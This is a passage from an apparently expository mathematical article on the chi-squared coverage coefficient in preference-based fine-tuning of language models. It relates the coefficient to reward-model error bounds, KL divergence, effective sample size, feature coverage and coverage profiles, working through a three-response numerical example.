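The chi-squared divergence is convex in the target policy and remains so after adding 1, so a mixture of two policies has a coefficient no larger than the corresponding weighted average of their coefficients. In the three-response example, the coefficient is 1.67 for always answering A and 1,000 for always answering C. A policy that picks between A and C with a fair coin has a coefficient of about 250, which is half the average of those two coefficients (about 501).

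Mixing with the reference policy has an exact formula. Suppose a system answers from π with probability λ and from π_ref otherwise. At every response, its likelihood ratio is λ times as far from 1 as the ratio for π, and squaring gives

$$C\big(\lambda\pi + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\rm ref}\big) = 1 + \lambda^2\big(C(\pi) - 1\big).$$

Taking half the answers from the reference policy thus lowers the coefficient in the table from 7.15 to 2.54. Convexity also helps with optimization. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so over the set of all policies, every local maximum of reward minus a multiple of C(π) is a global maximum. That guarantee does not extend to the weights of a neural network, because the probabilities depend nonlinearly on the weights.

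Another inherited property is the data-processing inequality: applying the same operation to draws from both distributions cannot raise an f-divergence. Merging responses into groups is one such operation. For a group G, the inequality amounts to

$$\frac{\big(\sum_{y\in G}\pi(y|x)\big)^2}{\sum_{y\in G}\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} \;\le\; \sum_{y\in G}\frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)},$$

with equality when every response in the group has the same ratio. Merging B and C in the example cuts the coefficient from 7.15 to 1.25, because B supplies nearly all of the group's reference probability and hides the excess of C. If someone sorts responses by topic or length and compares only the group frequencies, the result is a lower bound on C(π). A large value establishes poor coverage, but a small one does not establish good coverage. Cutting every response off after 100 tokens is also such an operation,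 so full responses have a coefficient at least as large as their openings do.

The coefficient is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies measures how well data from the trained policy would cover the reference policy, and in the example this lowers the coefficient from 7.15 to 2.51. The swapped value is smaller because the trained policy gives every response at least 0.19 times as often as the reference policy does. For the policy that always answers A, the coefficient is 1.67, but it becomes infinite when the policies are swapped. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) uses the smallest and largest likelihood ratios to bound how much the divergence can differ between the two directions. For the trained policy, its inequality places the swapped divergence between 0.01 and 4.5, a wide range around the actual value of 1.51.

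Finally, the logarithm of the coefficient for one prompt is a known quantity, the Rényi divergence of order 2. For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y P(y)^\alpha\, Q(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Setting α = 2 in the Rényi divergence gives the logarithm of the sum of P²/Q, which Nishiyama and Sason write as log(1 + χ²). Rényi divergences add across independent parts, so the coefficients multiply. If a response had 100 independent parts, each with a coefficient of 1.1, its overall coefficient would be about 13,800. Tokens in real text depend on one another, but the example illustrates how small differences can compound over a long answer.

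With many prompts, the order of the logarithm and the average matters. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines any divergence between two policies as the average of its per-prompt values. For the Rényi divergence, this means taking the logarithm for each prompt before averaging, and the result can fall well below log C(π). In the earlier example, a policy matches the reference model on 99% of prompts and has a coefficient of 1,000 on the rest. Its overall coefficient is 10.99, whose logarithm is 2.40. Averaging the per-prompt logarithms instead gives 0.07, the same value as for a policy with a coefficient of 1.07 on every prompt.

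## What does it say about a preference dataset?

A reward model fitted to responses from π_ref tends to be accurate on the kinds of response that π_ref often gives. The coefficient limits how much larger the model's average error can be on another policy's responses.

### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) be the reward model's error on one response, and let ε² be the mean of e² when prompts come from ρ and responses from π_ref. Write w for the likelihood ratio. Weighting each reference response by w turns an average over π_ref into an average over π, so

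$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. To prove it, we rescale w and |e| to u and v, each with mean square 1. Since (u − v)² is never negative, uv is at most (u² + v²)/2, which has mean 1. The mean of uv is therefore at most 1, and undoing the rescaling gives the inequality.

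Suppose r̂ has a root-mean-square error ε of 0.1 on the reference policy's responses, and C(π) = 25. Its mean absolute error under π is then at most √25 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the average score it gives π differs from π's true expected reward by at most 0.5. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves the same bound, but its "coverage coefficient" is the square root of 1 + χ², so a value of 5 there corresponds to 25 here. The paper also points out that preference labels usually aren't enough to compute ε², because it depends on the true reward.

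In the three-response example we do know the true reward. The reward model's scores for A and B are correct, but its score for C is too high by 3, and π_ref produces C once in a thousand responses. So ε² = 0.001 × 3² = 0.009, and ε is about 0.095.

| Target policy | Coefficient | Mean absolute error under the policy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.67 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 7.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
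| Trained, β = 0.25 | 690 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Always C | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

The bound is loose for the policy that always answers A, because the reward model happens to be right about A, but it is exact for the policy that always answers C. Equality holds when u = v everywhere, meaning the size of the error is proportional to the likelihood ratio. For any policy with a finite coefficient, setting |e| = kw makes both sides equal kC(π), so no factor smaller than √C(π) works for every possible error. Restricting rewards to a fixed range does not allow a smaller factor as long as the maximum ratio is finite, because k can be arbitrarily small.

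Training pushes the error toward being proportional to the likelihood ratio, because the KL-penalized solution gives the highest ratios to the highest-scoring responses, which include overrated ones. This is why the bound is so close for the two trained policies.

Huang, Block and colleagues describe the other factor, ε², as arguably the most common measure of a reward model's error. But they concede that it may not be the tightest measure and that bounds using it may be conservative.

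### Comparing two responses

Preference labels cannot control ε² in the inequality above, because they leave the absolute level of reward undetermined. The remedy is to measure the error in the difference between two responses:

$$d(x,y,y') = \big[\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big] - \big[r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big].$$

Now draw y from π and y′ from π_ref. In the dataset both responses come from π_ref, so the likelihood ratio for the whole pair is

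$$\frac{\pi(y|x)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y'|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y'|x)} = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}.$$

The second response cancels, and the mean squared ratio is still C(π). The same argument then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[|d|\big] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon_{\rm pair}^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\rm pair}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[d^2\big],$$

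with prompts from ρ on both sides. Huang and colleagues build their analysis on this form, since maximum likelihood on the labels controls ε_pair directly.

If the errors on single responses average zero for each prompt, ε_pair² is twice ε², because d is the difference of two independent errors. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses this relation to convert the error on pairs into the error on single responses. An error of 0.1 on single responses corresponds to 0.14 on pairs, which gives a pairwise bound of 0.71 when C(π) = 25.

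One can do better if the aim is only to estimate how much π gains over the reference policy in expected reward. The error in the estimated gain is the mean of (w − 1)e under π_ref. Since w − 1 averages zero on each prompt, subtracting the average error on that prompt from e changes nothing, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives a bound of

$$\sqrt{\big(C(\pi)-1\big)\,\varepsilon_{\rm pair}^2/2}.$$

With the same numbers, this is 0.49. It is zero when π = π_ref, as it should be, because a policy's gain over itself is zero under any reward model.

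When both responses come from π, the pair's ratio is a product of two likelihood ratios. Its mean square for a given prompt is C(π; x)², so the mean of C(π; x)² over prompts replaces the factor C(π) in the bound. With one prompt, C(π) = 25 and ε_pair = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.5 to 2.5. For the same C(π), squaring also makes the bound larger when coverage varies across prompts. The policy that matches the reference model on 99% of prompts and has a coefficient of 1,000 on the rest has C(π) = 10.99, and the bound for two of its own responses is about 100 times ε_pair. For a policy with a coefficient of 10.99 on every prompt, the bound is 10.99 times ε_pair.

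We can avoid the square if each response has its own reward, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Two responses from π can be compared by comparing each with the same response from π_ref and subtracting. The errors at worst add up, so the mean error is at most 2√C(π) times ε_pair, or 1.0 instead of 2.5 in the one-prompt case. For a single prompt, this method gives a smaller bound whenever the coefficient exceeds 4. It fails for circular preferences, because we then can't infer how A compares with B from how each compares with C. For general preferences, which may be circular, Huang and colleagues state one of their guarantees using the largest product of two likelihood ratios, one for each response.

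### Rare events

The inequality also limits how often π can do something that the reference policy rarely does. Pick any kind of response, such as those that contain a particular false claim, and replace |e| by a function equal to 1 on those responses and 0 on all others. Its mean is the probability of the event E. So is its mean square, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. Hence

$$P_{\pi}(E) \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,P_{\pi_{\rm ref}}(E)}.$$

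If C(π) = 4, an event E with probability 0.0001 under the reference policy has probability at most √0.0004 = 0.02 under π. The exact maximum is p + √((C(π) − 1)p(1 − p)), where p is the reference probability of E, or about 0.0174 here. A policy reaches this maximum by scaling up the reference probabilities of all responses in E by one factor and scaling down the rest by another.

Even a coefficient as small as 4 allows a 174-fold increase in a rare behaviour. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, about two of the 20,000 responses would show that behaviour, while the policy might show it in one response out of 58. At this coefficient, the event bound gives no information about anything the reference policy does at least 25% of the time, because the right-hand side is then 1 or more.

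Huang and colleagues use the event bound to fill a gap in the pairwise inequality. In their training method, as in DPO, the implicit scores come from the policy and can differ by more than true rewards can. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, Huang and colleagues cap score differences at 2R before measuring the error on the data. A difference above 2R is wrong by at least R, because true rewards differ by at most R. Such errors are rare under π_ref when ε_pair is small, and the event bound then limits how often they occur under π. The argument multiplies the pairwise bound by a factor of at most 2V/R, where V is the largest difference between implicit scores that the method allows.

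### Effective sample size

The effective sample size from importance sampling suggests a similar reading of a preference dataset: n pairs from π_ref are worth about n/C(π) pairs when the question is about π. With C(π) = 25, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would count as 4,000. The error-transfer inequality gives a reason for this. In the usual theory of maximum likelihood, ε_pair² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so C(π)ε_pair² shrinks in proportion to C(π)/n. The bound for π is then the one that n/C(π) pairs would give for the reference policy itself. (How this turns into a bound on regret is a later question.)

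The reading is literally true when π is the reference policy restricted to a subset of its outputs. For example, if π is restricted to the half of the reference policy's essays that have no factual errors, its coefficient is 2. Among 1,000 reference essays, about 500 have no factual errors, and each of those is a draw from π.

For other policies, n/C(π) is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 technical report by Kong. Strictly, the effective sample size is the number of draws from the target that would estimate a given average as precisely as the weighted draws do. This number depends on which average is being estimated, but Kong's approximation gives the same number for every average. Elvira and colleagues object that the same weighted sample can estimate one average well and another very badly. They also criticize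 the version that practitioners compute from the sampled weights, because it always lies between 1 and the number of draws and so cannot show that the true variance is infinite.

The three-response example supports their objection. For the policy trained with β = 0.5, 1,000 pairs have an effective size of about 140. But the dataset has around 480 comparisons of A with B and only about two that involve C, so 140 is too low an estimate of the information about A against B and far too high for C.

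The rule is better supported as a worst-case statement, since the earlier bound on the mean squared error holds for every bounded function. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) prove that bound in *Importance Sampling*. They also prove that, for functions with values between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 12C(π)/m after m draws. The bound on the squared error is informative only once m exceeds C(π). For unbounded functions, the coefficient alone is not enough, and their bound involves higher powers of the likelihood ratio.

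Published results differ on how many draws are needed because they place different demands on the estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that, under a condition that often holds in practice, the number is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, which can be far smaller than the coefficient. If the target is a normal distribution shifted by three standard deviations, that exponential is about 90, while the coefficient is about 8,100. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) finds that a number of draws close to the chi-squared divergence is necessary if the estimate must be accurate for every function in a broad class. In Agapiou and colleagues' account of this result, the class contains the functions with a bounded mean square under the distribution that supplied the draws. A bound on ε² puts a reward model's error in such a class, so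 the larger number applies when nothing else is known about the error.

### How often a response appears

If a policy always gives the same response to a single prompt, its coefficient C(π) is 1/p, where p is the response's reference probability. A dataset of n pairs for that prompt contains 2n responses, so the response appears 2np = 2n/C(π) times on average.

Huang and colleagues use a response at the limit of what data can show, with C(π) = 2n. It is expected to appear once in the dataset, but for large n there is a 37% chance that it never appears. Their example has two such responses, one excellent and one bad. With probability of about 14%, the dataset contains neither, and nothing in the labels indicates which is which.

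When a dataset has many prompts, only the responses to a given prompt count for that prompt. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues had 600 responses to each prompt, so a response with a per-prompt coefficient of 600 would appear about once, even though the whole dataset has 300,000 pairs.

For policies that vary their responses, 2n/C(π) is not the expected number of times a particular response appears in the data. The policy restricted to essays without factual errors has a coefficient of 2, so 2n/C(π) equals n. That is the expected number of error-free essays in the data, but any particular essay will almost certainly be missing.

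### What the coefficient leaves out

C(π) depends only on the prompt distribution and the two policies' probabilities. Replacing every label with a coin flip or cutting the dataset from 100,000 pairs to 100 would leave it unchanged. Both changes would instead raise ε_pair in the error-transfer inequality. A labeller's consistent bias would also raise ε_pair, but the labels alone would not reveal the bias.

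The coefficient doesn't measure how good a policy is either. In the three-response example, the policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 2.5 and a true expected reward of 0, while the policy trained with β = 0.5 has a coefficient of 7.15 and a true expected reward of 0.85. The lower coefficient means only that the data make it easier to establish how poorly the always-B policy performs.

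The coefficient ignores similarity between responses. If two essays differ by one comma, labels on the first are good evidence about the second, but they don't affect the second's likelihood ratio. In the extreme case, where the target gives only responses that are missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) describes a problem where the concentrability coefficient is infinite but learning from the data is still possible. Other measures, such as the one *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) adopts for preference data, take into account which reward functions the model class allows. Such a class may be unable to produce the worst-case error in the inequality above.

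C(π) also doesn't reflect a change in the mix of prompts, but this is simple to fix. Tang and colleagues compare the full distribution of prompts and responses in use with the one in the data. In the squared form used here, they show that the resulting coefficient is at most the mean squared ratio of prompt probabilities times the largest per-prompt coefficient. In the earlier example, with 90% cooking prompts in the data and an equal mix of cooking and medicine in use, the mean squared prompt ratio is 2.78. If a policy has a coefficient of 1 on cooking and 4 on medicine, the product is 11.1 and the exact value is 10.3. Averaging over the dataset's own prompts gives only 1.3, which would make the error bound look almost three times as tight as it is. If the policy departs from the reference model on cooking instead, so that the two coefficients are swapped, the exact value falls to 3.6 while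 the product stays at 11.1, so the product can be a loose upper bound.

Whether a dataset has good coverage depends on the policy. The same 1,000 pairs have a coefficient of 1.67 for the policy that always answers A and 690 for the policy trained with β = 0.25. Rashidinejad and colleagues contrast their single-policy coefficient with a uniform one, which takes the maximum over all policies. For a language model, that maximum is enormous and gives almost no information about the policies anyone would want to use.

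Naming the policy also suggests which data to collect next. Tang and colleagues observe that more labels can reduce the reward model's error on the data, while labels on responses closer to those of π reduce the coefficient, but they derive no rule for dividing a budget between the two. If each response in a new dataset is drawn from π or π_ref with equal probability, the likelihood ratio of π to the mixture is at most 2, and so is the coefficient. For the policy trained with β = 0.25, the coefficient drops from 690 to 1.73. But 1.73 applies only to the policy that supplied the new responses. Training on the new labels produces a different policy, which has its own coefficient.

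## How does it differ from KL divergence and other measures of coverage?

KL divergence, the L1 coefficient and the maximum ratio all summarize the same likelihood ratios, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), but they give different weight to responses that almost never appear in the data. Other measures also account for which mistakes a reward model can make, or record how often the ratio is large.

### Three averages of one ratio

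Write w for the likelihood ratio, with prompts drawn from ρ and responses from π. KL divergence is the mean of log w, so exp(KL) is the geometric mean of w. The coefficient C(π) is the arithmetic mean of w, and C∞ is its largest value. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and neither exceeds the largest of them. Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) \;\le\; \log C(\pi) \;\le\; \log C_\infty.$$

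The left-hand inequality holds because the logarithm lies on or below each of its tangent lines, so log w ≤ log c + w/c − 1 for any positive c. Setting c = C(π) and averaging over π turns the right-hand side into log C(π) + 1 − 1 = log C(π).

| Target policy | KL | exp(KL) | C(π) | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy restricted to a set of probability 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
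| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 6.27 | 8.26 | 16 |
| Standard normal shifted by μ = 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 54.6 | infinite |

The three averages agree only when every response from the target has the same ratio, as in the first row. They spread further apart as the ratio varies more. They can also rank policies differently. The restricted policy has a larger KL divergence from the reference policy than the shifted normal does, but a coefficient less than a fifth as large.

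Huang and colleagues use a weaker inequality, that KL divergence is at most C(π) − 1, which is twice the half chi-squared divergence. For the shifted normal, whose KL divergence is 2, this gives an upper bound of 53.6, while log C(π) gives 4. They also note that chi-squared divergence has no such upper bound in terms of KL divergence.

### A response that KL divergence barely registers

Suppose there is one prompt, and the reference policy gives a particular response z with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The target gives z with probability 0.01 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, so that every other response has a ratio of about 0.99. Then

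$$\mathrm{KL} \approx 0.01\log(10^{8}) + 0.99\log(0.99) \approx 0.17, \qquad C(\pi) \approx \frac{0.01^2}{10^{-10}} + 0.98 \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

The maximum ratio is 100 million. The reference policy restricted to 84% of its own responses has the same KL divergence as the target, 0.17, but a coefficient of 1.19. A dataset of a million pairs would be excellent evidence about that restricted policy, but it would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing z, which the target gives in 1% of its answers.

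KL divergence stays small because it multiplies the probability 0.01 by the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 18.4, while the coefficient multiplies the same probability by the ratio itself. If the target produced z half as often but with a ratio of 10¹⁶, the KL divergence would still be about 0.18 and the coefficient would be 50 trillion. Repeatedly halving the probability and squaring the ratio makes the coefficient grow without bound while the KL divergence stays below 0.19, so bounding the KL divergence alone does not bound C(π).

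A limit on the maximum ratio as well does restore a bound. Since w has mean 1 under π_ref, KL divergence is the mean of w log w − w + 1 over the reference policy's responses, and χ² is the mean of (w − 1)². Neither quantity is ever negative, and the second divided by the first increases with w. If no ratio exceeds M, it follows that

$$C(\pi) - 1 \;\le\; \frac{(M-1)^2}{M\log M - M + 1}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

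For large M, the fraction is close to M/(log M − 1). In the example with z, the bound is within 0.1% of the true value.

Suppose the reward model is correct everywhere except that it overrates z by 1. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, ε², is then 10⁻¹⁰, and its mean absolute error under the target is 0.01, which equals √(C(π)ε²). When rewards are between 0 and 1, a response that makes up 1% of the target's answers can't change the average reward by more than 0.01. The large coefficient matters when ε² is all that is known about the errors. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 10, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. This calculation doesn't show how a KL penalty affects training, because training can keep raising the probability of z.

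### When the maximum ratio is the right measure

The coefficient controls the mean absolute error under the target but not the mean squared error. For that one needs

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[w\,e^2] \le C_\infty\,\varepsilon^2,$$

which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, proves in a more general form. The survey goes on to say that if the error can be any function at all, the constant becomes the mean squared ratio, which is C(π). The response z is a counterexample. The mean squared error under the target is 0.01, which equals C∞ε², whereas C(π)ε² is only 0.0001. The survey's remark does hold for the square of the mean error, and that is enough for estimating a policy's average reward. Squared error matters if the scores of individual responses have to be accurate.

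Theorists also use the maximum ratio because it makes assumptions easy to state. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a finite limit on the ratio of any trajectory's probability under the best policy to its probability under the data-generating policy. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a limit at each step is often enough, and this can be a far weaker assumption. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) constructs problems in which the largest ratio at any step is 2 but the largest ratio for a trajectory of H steps is $2^H$, or 1,024 for ten steps.

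For a language model, the limits on the per-step ratio and the whole-response ratio are the same. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, so the last state and action together contain the whole response, and their ratio is the ratio for the whole response. Measuring one step at a time therefore doesn't weaken the coverage requirement for long responses.

### The mean of 1/π_ref

Another measure averages the inverse of the reference probability over the target's responses:

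$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right] = \sum_x \rho(x)\sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}.$$

This sum is never smaller than C(π), because it has π(y|x) where C(π) has π(y|x)², and a probability is at least as large as its square. The two are equal when the target policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response to a given prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines its coverage of a single policy only for deterministic policies, so the two measures are equal in that setting.

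C(π) can be far smaller than the mean of 1/π_ref when policies vary their responses. If π and π_ref both choose uniformly among the same K responses, C(π) is 1 and the mean of 1/π_ref is K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so by the second measure even the reference policy would be very poorly covered by its own data.

The two measures answer different questions. Imagine collecting m responses from π_ref, each with a noisy score of variance 1, and estimating the reward of every response separately by averaging its scores. A response y appears about mπ_ref(y|x) times for a single prompt, so its estimate has a variance of about 1/(mπ_ref(y|x)). For a typical response from π, the variance is then the mean of 1/π_ref divided by m. The estimated average reward of π, however, combines many independent errors that partly cancel:

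$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)^2\cdot\frac{1}{m\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} = \frac{C(\pi;x)}{m}.$$

With 100 equally likely responses and 1,000 scores, each response's estimated reward has a variance of about 0.1, while the estimated average reward has a variance of about 0.001. The mean of 1/π_ref is suited to estimating the reward of each response, and C(π) is suited to comparing average rewards.

A cruder measure, one divided by the smallest probability in the data, ignores the target policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls this type of parameter "reachability". For the policy trained with β = 0.5 in the three-response example, C(π) is 7.15, the mean of 1/π_ref is 79, and the reachability measure is 1,000.

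### Counting only the errors a reward model can make

All the measures so far treat every response as unrelated to every other. A reward model generalizes, however, because it computes scores from shared features, and this rules out many patterns of error. Zhan and colleagues build this into their coefficient. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of reward functions that the model can represent, and for each r in it let

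$$\Delta_r(x,y,y') = \big[r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]$$

be the amount by which r underestimates the advantage of y over y′. With π_ref as the baseline, their coefficient is

$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal R} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\Delta_r^2\big]}}\right\},$$

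where prompts come from ρ. The numerator is the average amount by which r undervalues the target relative to the reference policy, and the denominator is the size of the same function's error on the data. The coefficient is large only if some function in the class fits the data well and still badly undervalues the target.

This coefficient is on the scale of a square root, so its square is the quantity to compare with C(π). Zhan and colleagues bound the square by the maximum ratio and state that it reaches this bound when $\mathcal{R}$ contains every function. When both responses in a pair come from π_ref, the worst case is actually smaller. The denominator is then the pairwise error ε_pair, and the earlier bound on the error in a policy's estimated gain limits the numerator to √((C(π) − 1)/2) times ε_pair. Hence

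$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2 \le \frac{C(\pi) - 1}{2},$$

with equality when the class contains every function. The right-hand side is the half chi-squared divergence, so C(π) describes what happens to this coefficient when nothing is known about the reward.

In the three-response example, suppose the reward model's score depends only on whether a response contains a factual error. B and C both contain one, so they must get the same score. For the policy that always answers C, the squared reward-class coefficient is then 0.75, compared with 499.5 for a class that contains every function. It is lower because, in the restricted class, every comparison of A with B is also evidence about how A compares with C, even though the data contain almost no examples of C.

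The coefficient's value depends on the baseline policy. *Sail into the Headwind* allows any baseline and suggests using the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset to keep the coefficient small. Zhan and colleagues point out that the coefficient is zero if the baseline is the target policy itself, since every reward function gives a policy zero advantage over itself.

Computing the reward-class coefficient requires the true reward, which nobody observes, and a search over every function that a neural network can represent. C(π) requires neither, and it is the same for every reward model, whatever the network's architecture. However, it does not account for generalization between similar responses. Huang and colleagues note that some earlier guarantees use tighter measures that reflect the structure of the policy or reward class, but that their own proof techniques do not appear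 to support such measures.

### Linear features

Generalization is easiest to calculate when rewards are linear. Suppose a vector φ(x, y) lists d features of a response, such as its length or whether it cites a source, and every reward function in the class is a weighted sum θ·φ(x, y). Feature coverage is then

$$C_{\rm feat}(\pi) = \bar\phi_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi, \qquad \bar\phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[\phi\phi^\top],$$

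assuming that Σ has an inverse. It is small if the data vary enough in the direction of the target's average features, even if the target's individual responses never appear. The scale of the features doesn't matter, because measuring length in characters instead of words changes Σ to compensate.

Feature coverage never exceeds C(π). For any weights θ, reweighting the data by w and applying Cauchy-Schwarz gives

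$$(\theta^\top\bar\phi_\pi)^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[w\,\theta^\top\phi]\big)^2 \le C(\pi)\,\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta.$$

Choosing θ = Σ⁻¹φ̄_π makes the left-hand side C_feat² and the right-hand side C(π)C_feat, and dividing by C_feat finishes the proof. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses the same argument to show that feature coverage is at most the maximum ratio, with the mean squared ratio as an intermediate step.

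Their paper also explains why C_feat can be smaller than the mean square of the likelihood ratio w. To estimate the target policy's average of a function that is linear in the features, one can weight the data by φ̄_π^⊤Σ⁻¹φ(x, y) instead of w. The mean square of this weight under π_ref is C_feat. The weight may be negative and need not average 1, so it is not a ratio of probabilities. It is the best linear approximation to w, so C_feat leaves out the part of w that the features cannot express.

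The shifted normal shows how this works. Take a constant and the response y itself as features, so that rewards are straight-line functions of y. Feature coverage is 1 + μ², which is 5 for a shift of 2, compared with a coefficient of 54.6. Allowing quadratic rewards raises it to 13, and cubic rewards to 23.7. Each additional power of y adds one term of the series

$$1 + \mu^2 + \frac{\mu^4}{2!} + \frac{\mu^6}{3!} + \cdots = e^{\mu^2} = C(\pi).$$

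The coefficient is the limit of feature coverage as the reward class grows. Feature coverage equals the coefficient when every response has its own feature, the case in which *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* recovers the chi-squared divergence. For smaller reward classes, the gap between the two can be infinite. For example, a target with mean 0 and variance 2 has an infinite coefficient, but its feature coverage for straight-line rewards is 1 because its average features are the same as those of the reference policy.

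For preference labels, the differences φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) replace the features, since anything common to both responses cancels. Zhan and colleagues show that a version of their coefficient computed from the dataset is at most the corresponding linear measure. These reductions all depend on the linear model being correct. In the shifted normal example, if the true reward is cubic, a straight-line reward model can be badly wrong about the target even though the feature coverage is only 5.

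### How often the ratio is large

A single average can't distinguish a target with moderately large ratios everywhere from one with a huge ratio on a few responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, keep this information by recording how often the ratio reaches each threshold N. In the notation used here, their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) = P_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} \ge N\right], \qquad N \ge 1.$$

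A small value means good coverage. The paper applies the profile to pretraining, with the distribution of the training text as π and the trained model as π_ref, but the definition works for any two policies.

If the thresholds also run from 0 to 1, the area under the profile is exactly C(π), because the mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds each level. The maximum ratio is the threshold beyond which the profile is zero. Markov's inequality gives a bound at each separate threshold. Every response with a ratio of at least N contributes at least N to the mean, so

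$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) \le \frac{C(\pi)}{N}.$$

Chen and colleagues use KL divergence to prove a different bound, KL/log(N/e), which is useful only when N is above e, about 2.7. Neither bound is always better.

| Target policy | Threshold N | Exact profile | C(π)/N | KL/log(N/e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shifted by 2 | 100 | 9.6% | 55% | 55% |
| Normal shifted by 2 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 34% |
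| Gives z 1% of the time | 1,000 | 1% | over 100% | 2.9% |
| Gives z 1% of the time | 100 million | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For the shifted normal, the bound from C(π) falls much faster than the bound from KL divergence as the threshold rises. For the policy that gives z, C(π) provides no useful bound at a threshold of 1,000, while KL divergence correctly limits poorly covered responses to a few percent. Because the coefficient is more sensitive to extreme ratios, it is less informative about how common moderately large ones are.

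In best-of-N sampling, the threshold corresponds to the order of the number of samples drawn. For tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, Chen and colleagues show that drawing on the order of N samples from the reference policy, instead of answering with π, lowers the success rate by an amount proportional to Cov_N. Roughly, N samples from π_ref are likely to miss a response that π gives more than N times as often as π_ref does. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence fell steadily during training, although coverage sometimes got worse. The profile predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did for large N, and about equally well for small N. The final KL divergence also grew in proportion to response length, but the profile did not.

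The profile can also show that a comparison with the target is still useful when C(π) is very large. For one prompt, suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and R and that a share δ of the target's responses have ratios of N or more. If we remove those responses and rescale the remaining probabilities, the trimmed policy's expected reward differs from the target's by at most δR, and its coefficient is at most N/(1 − δ). Removing z lowers the coefficient from a million to almost exactly 1 and changes the expected reward by at most 0.01R. For the normal shifted by 2, removing the 2.3% of responses with the largest ratios lowers the coefficient only from 54.6 to 28.6. Trimming helps much less here because large ratios are spread over many of the target's responses.

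## How many comparisons are needed to match a well-covered policy?

A learner that maximizes estimated reward alone may need data that cover every policy it could choose. If it first subtracts a multiple of each policy's coefficient from that policy's estimated reward, the number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is trying to match, even if they cover other policies badly.

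### Two kinds of guarantee

Let π* be any comparator and C* its coefficient. Write Ĵ(π) for the average score that the reward model r̂ gives π, and ε for the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the reference policy's responses. A greedy learner returns the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ in some class of policies Π. Its regret has three parts:

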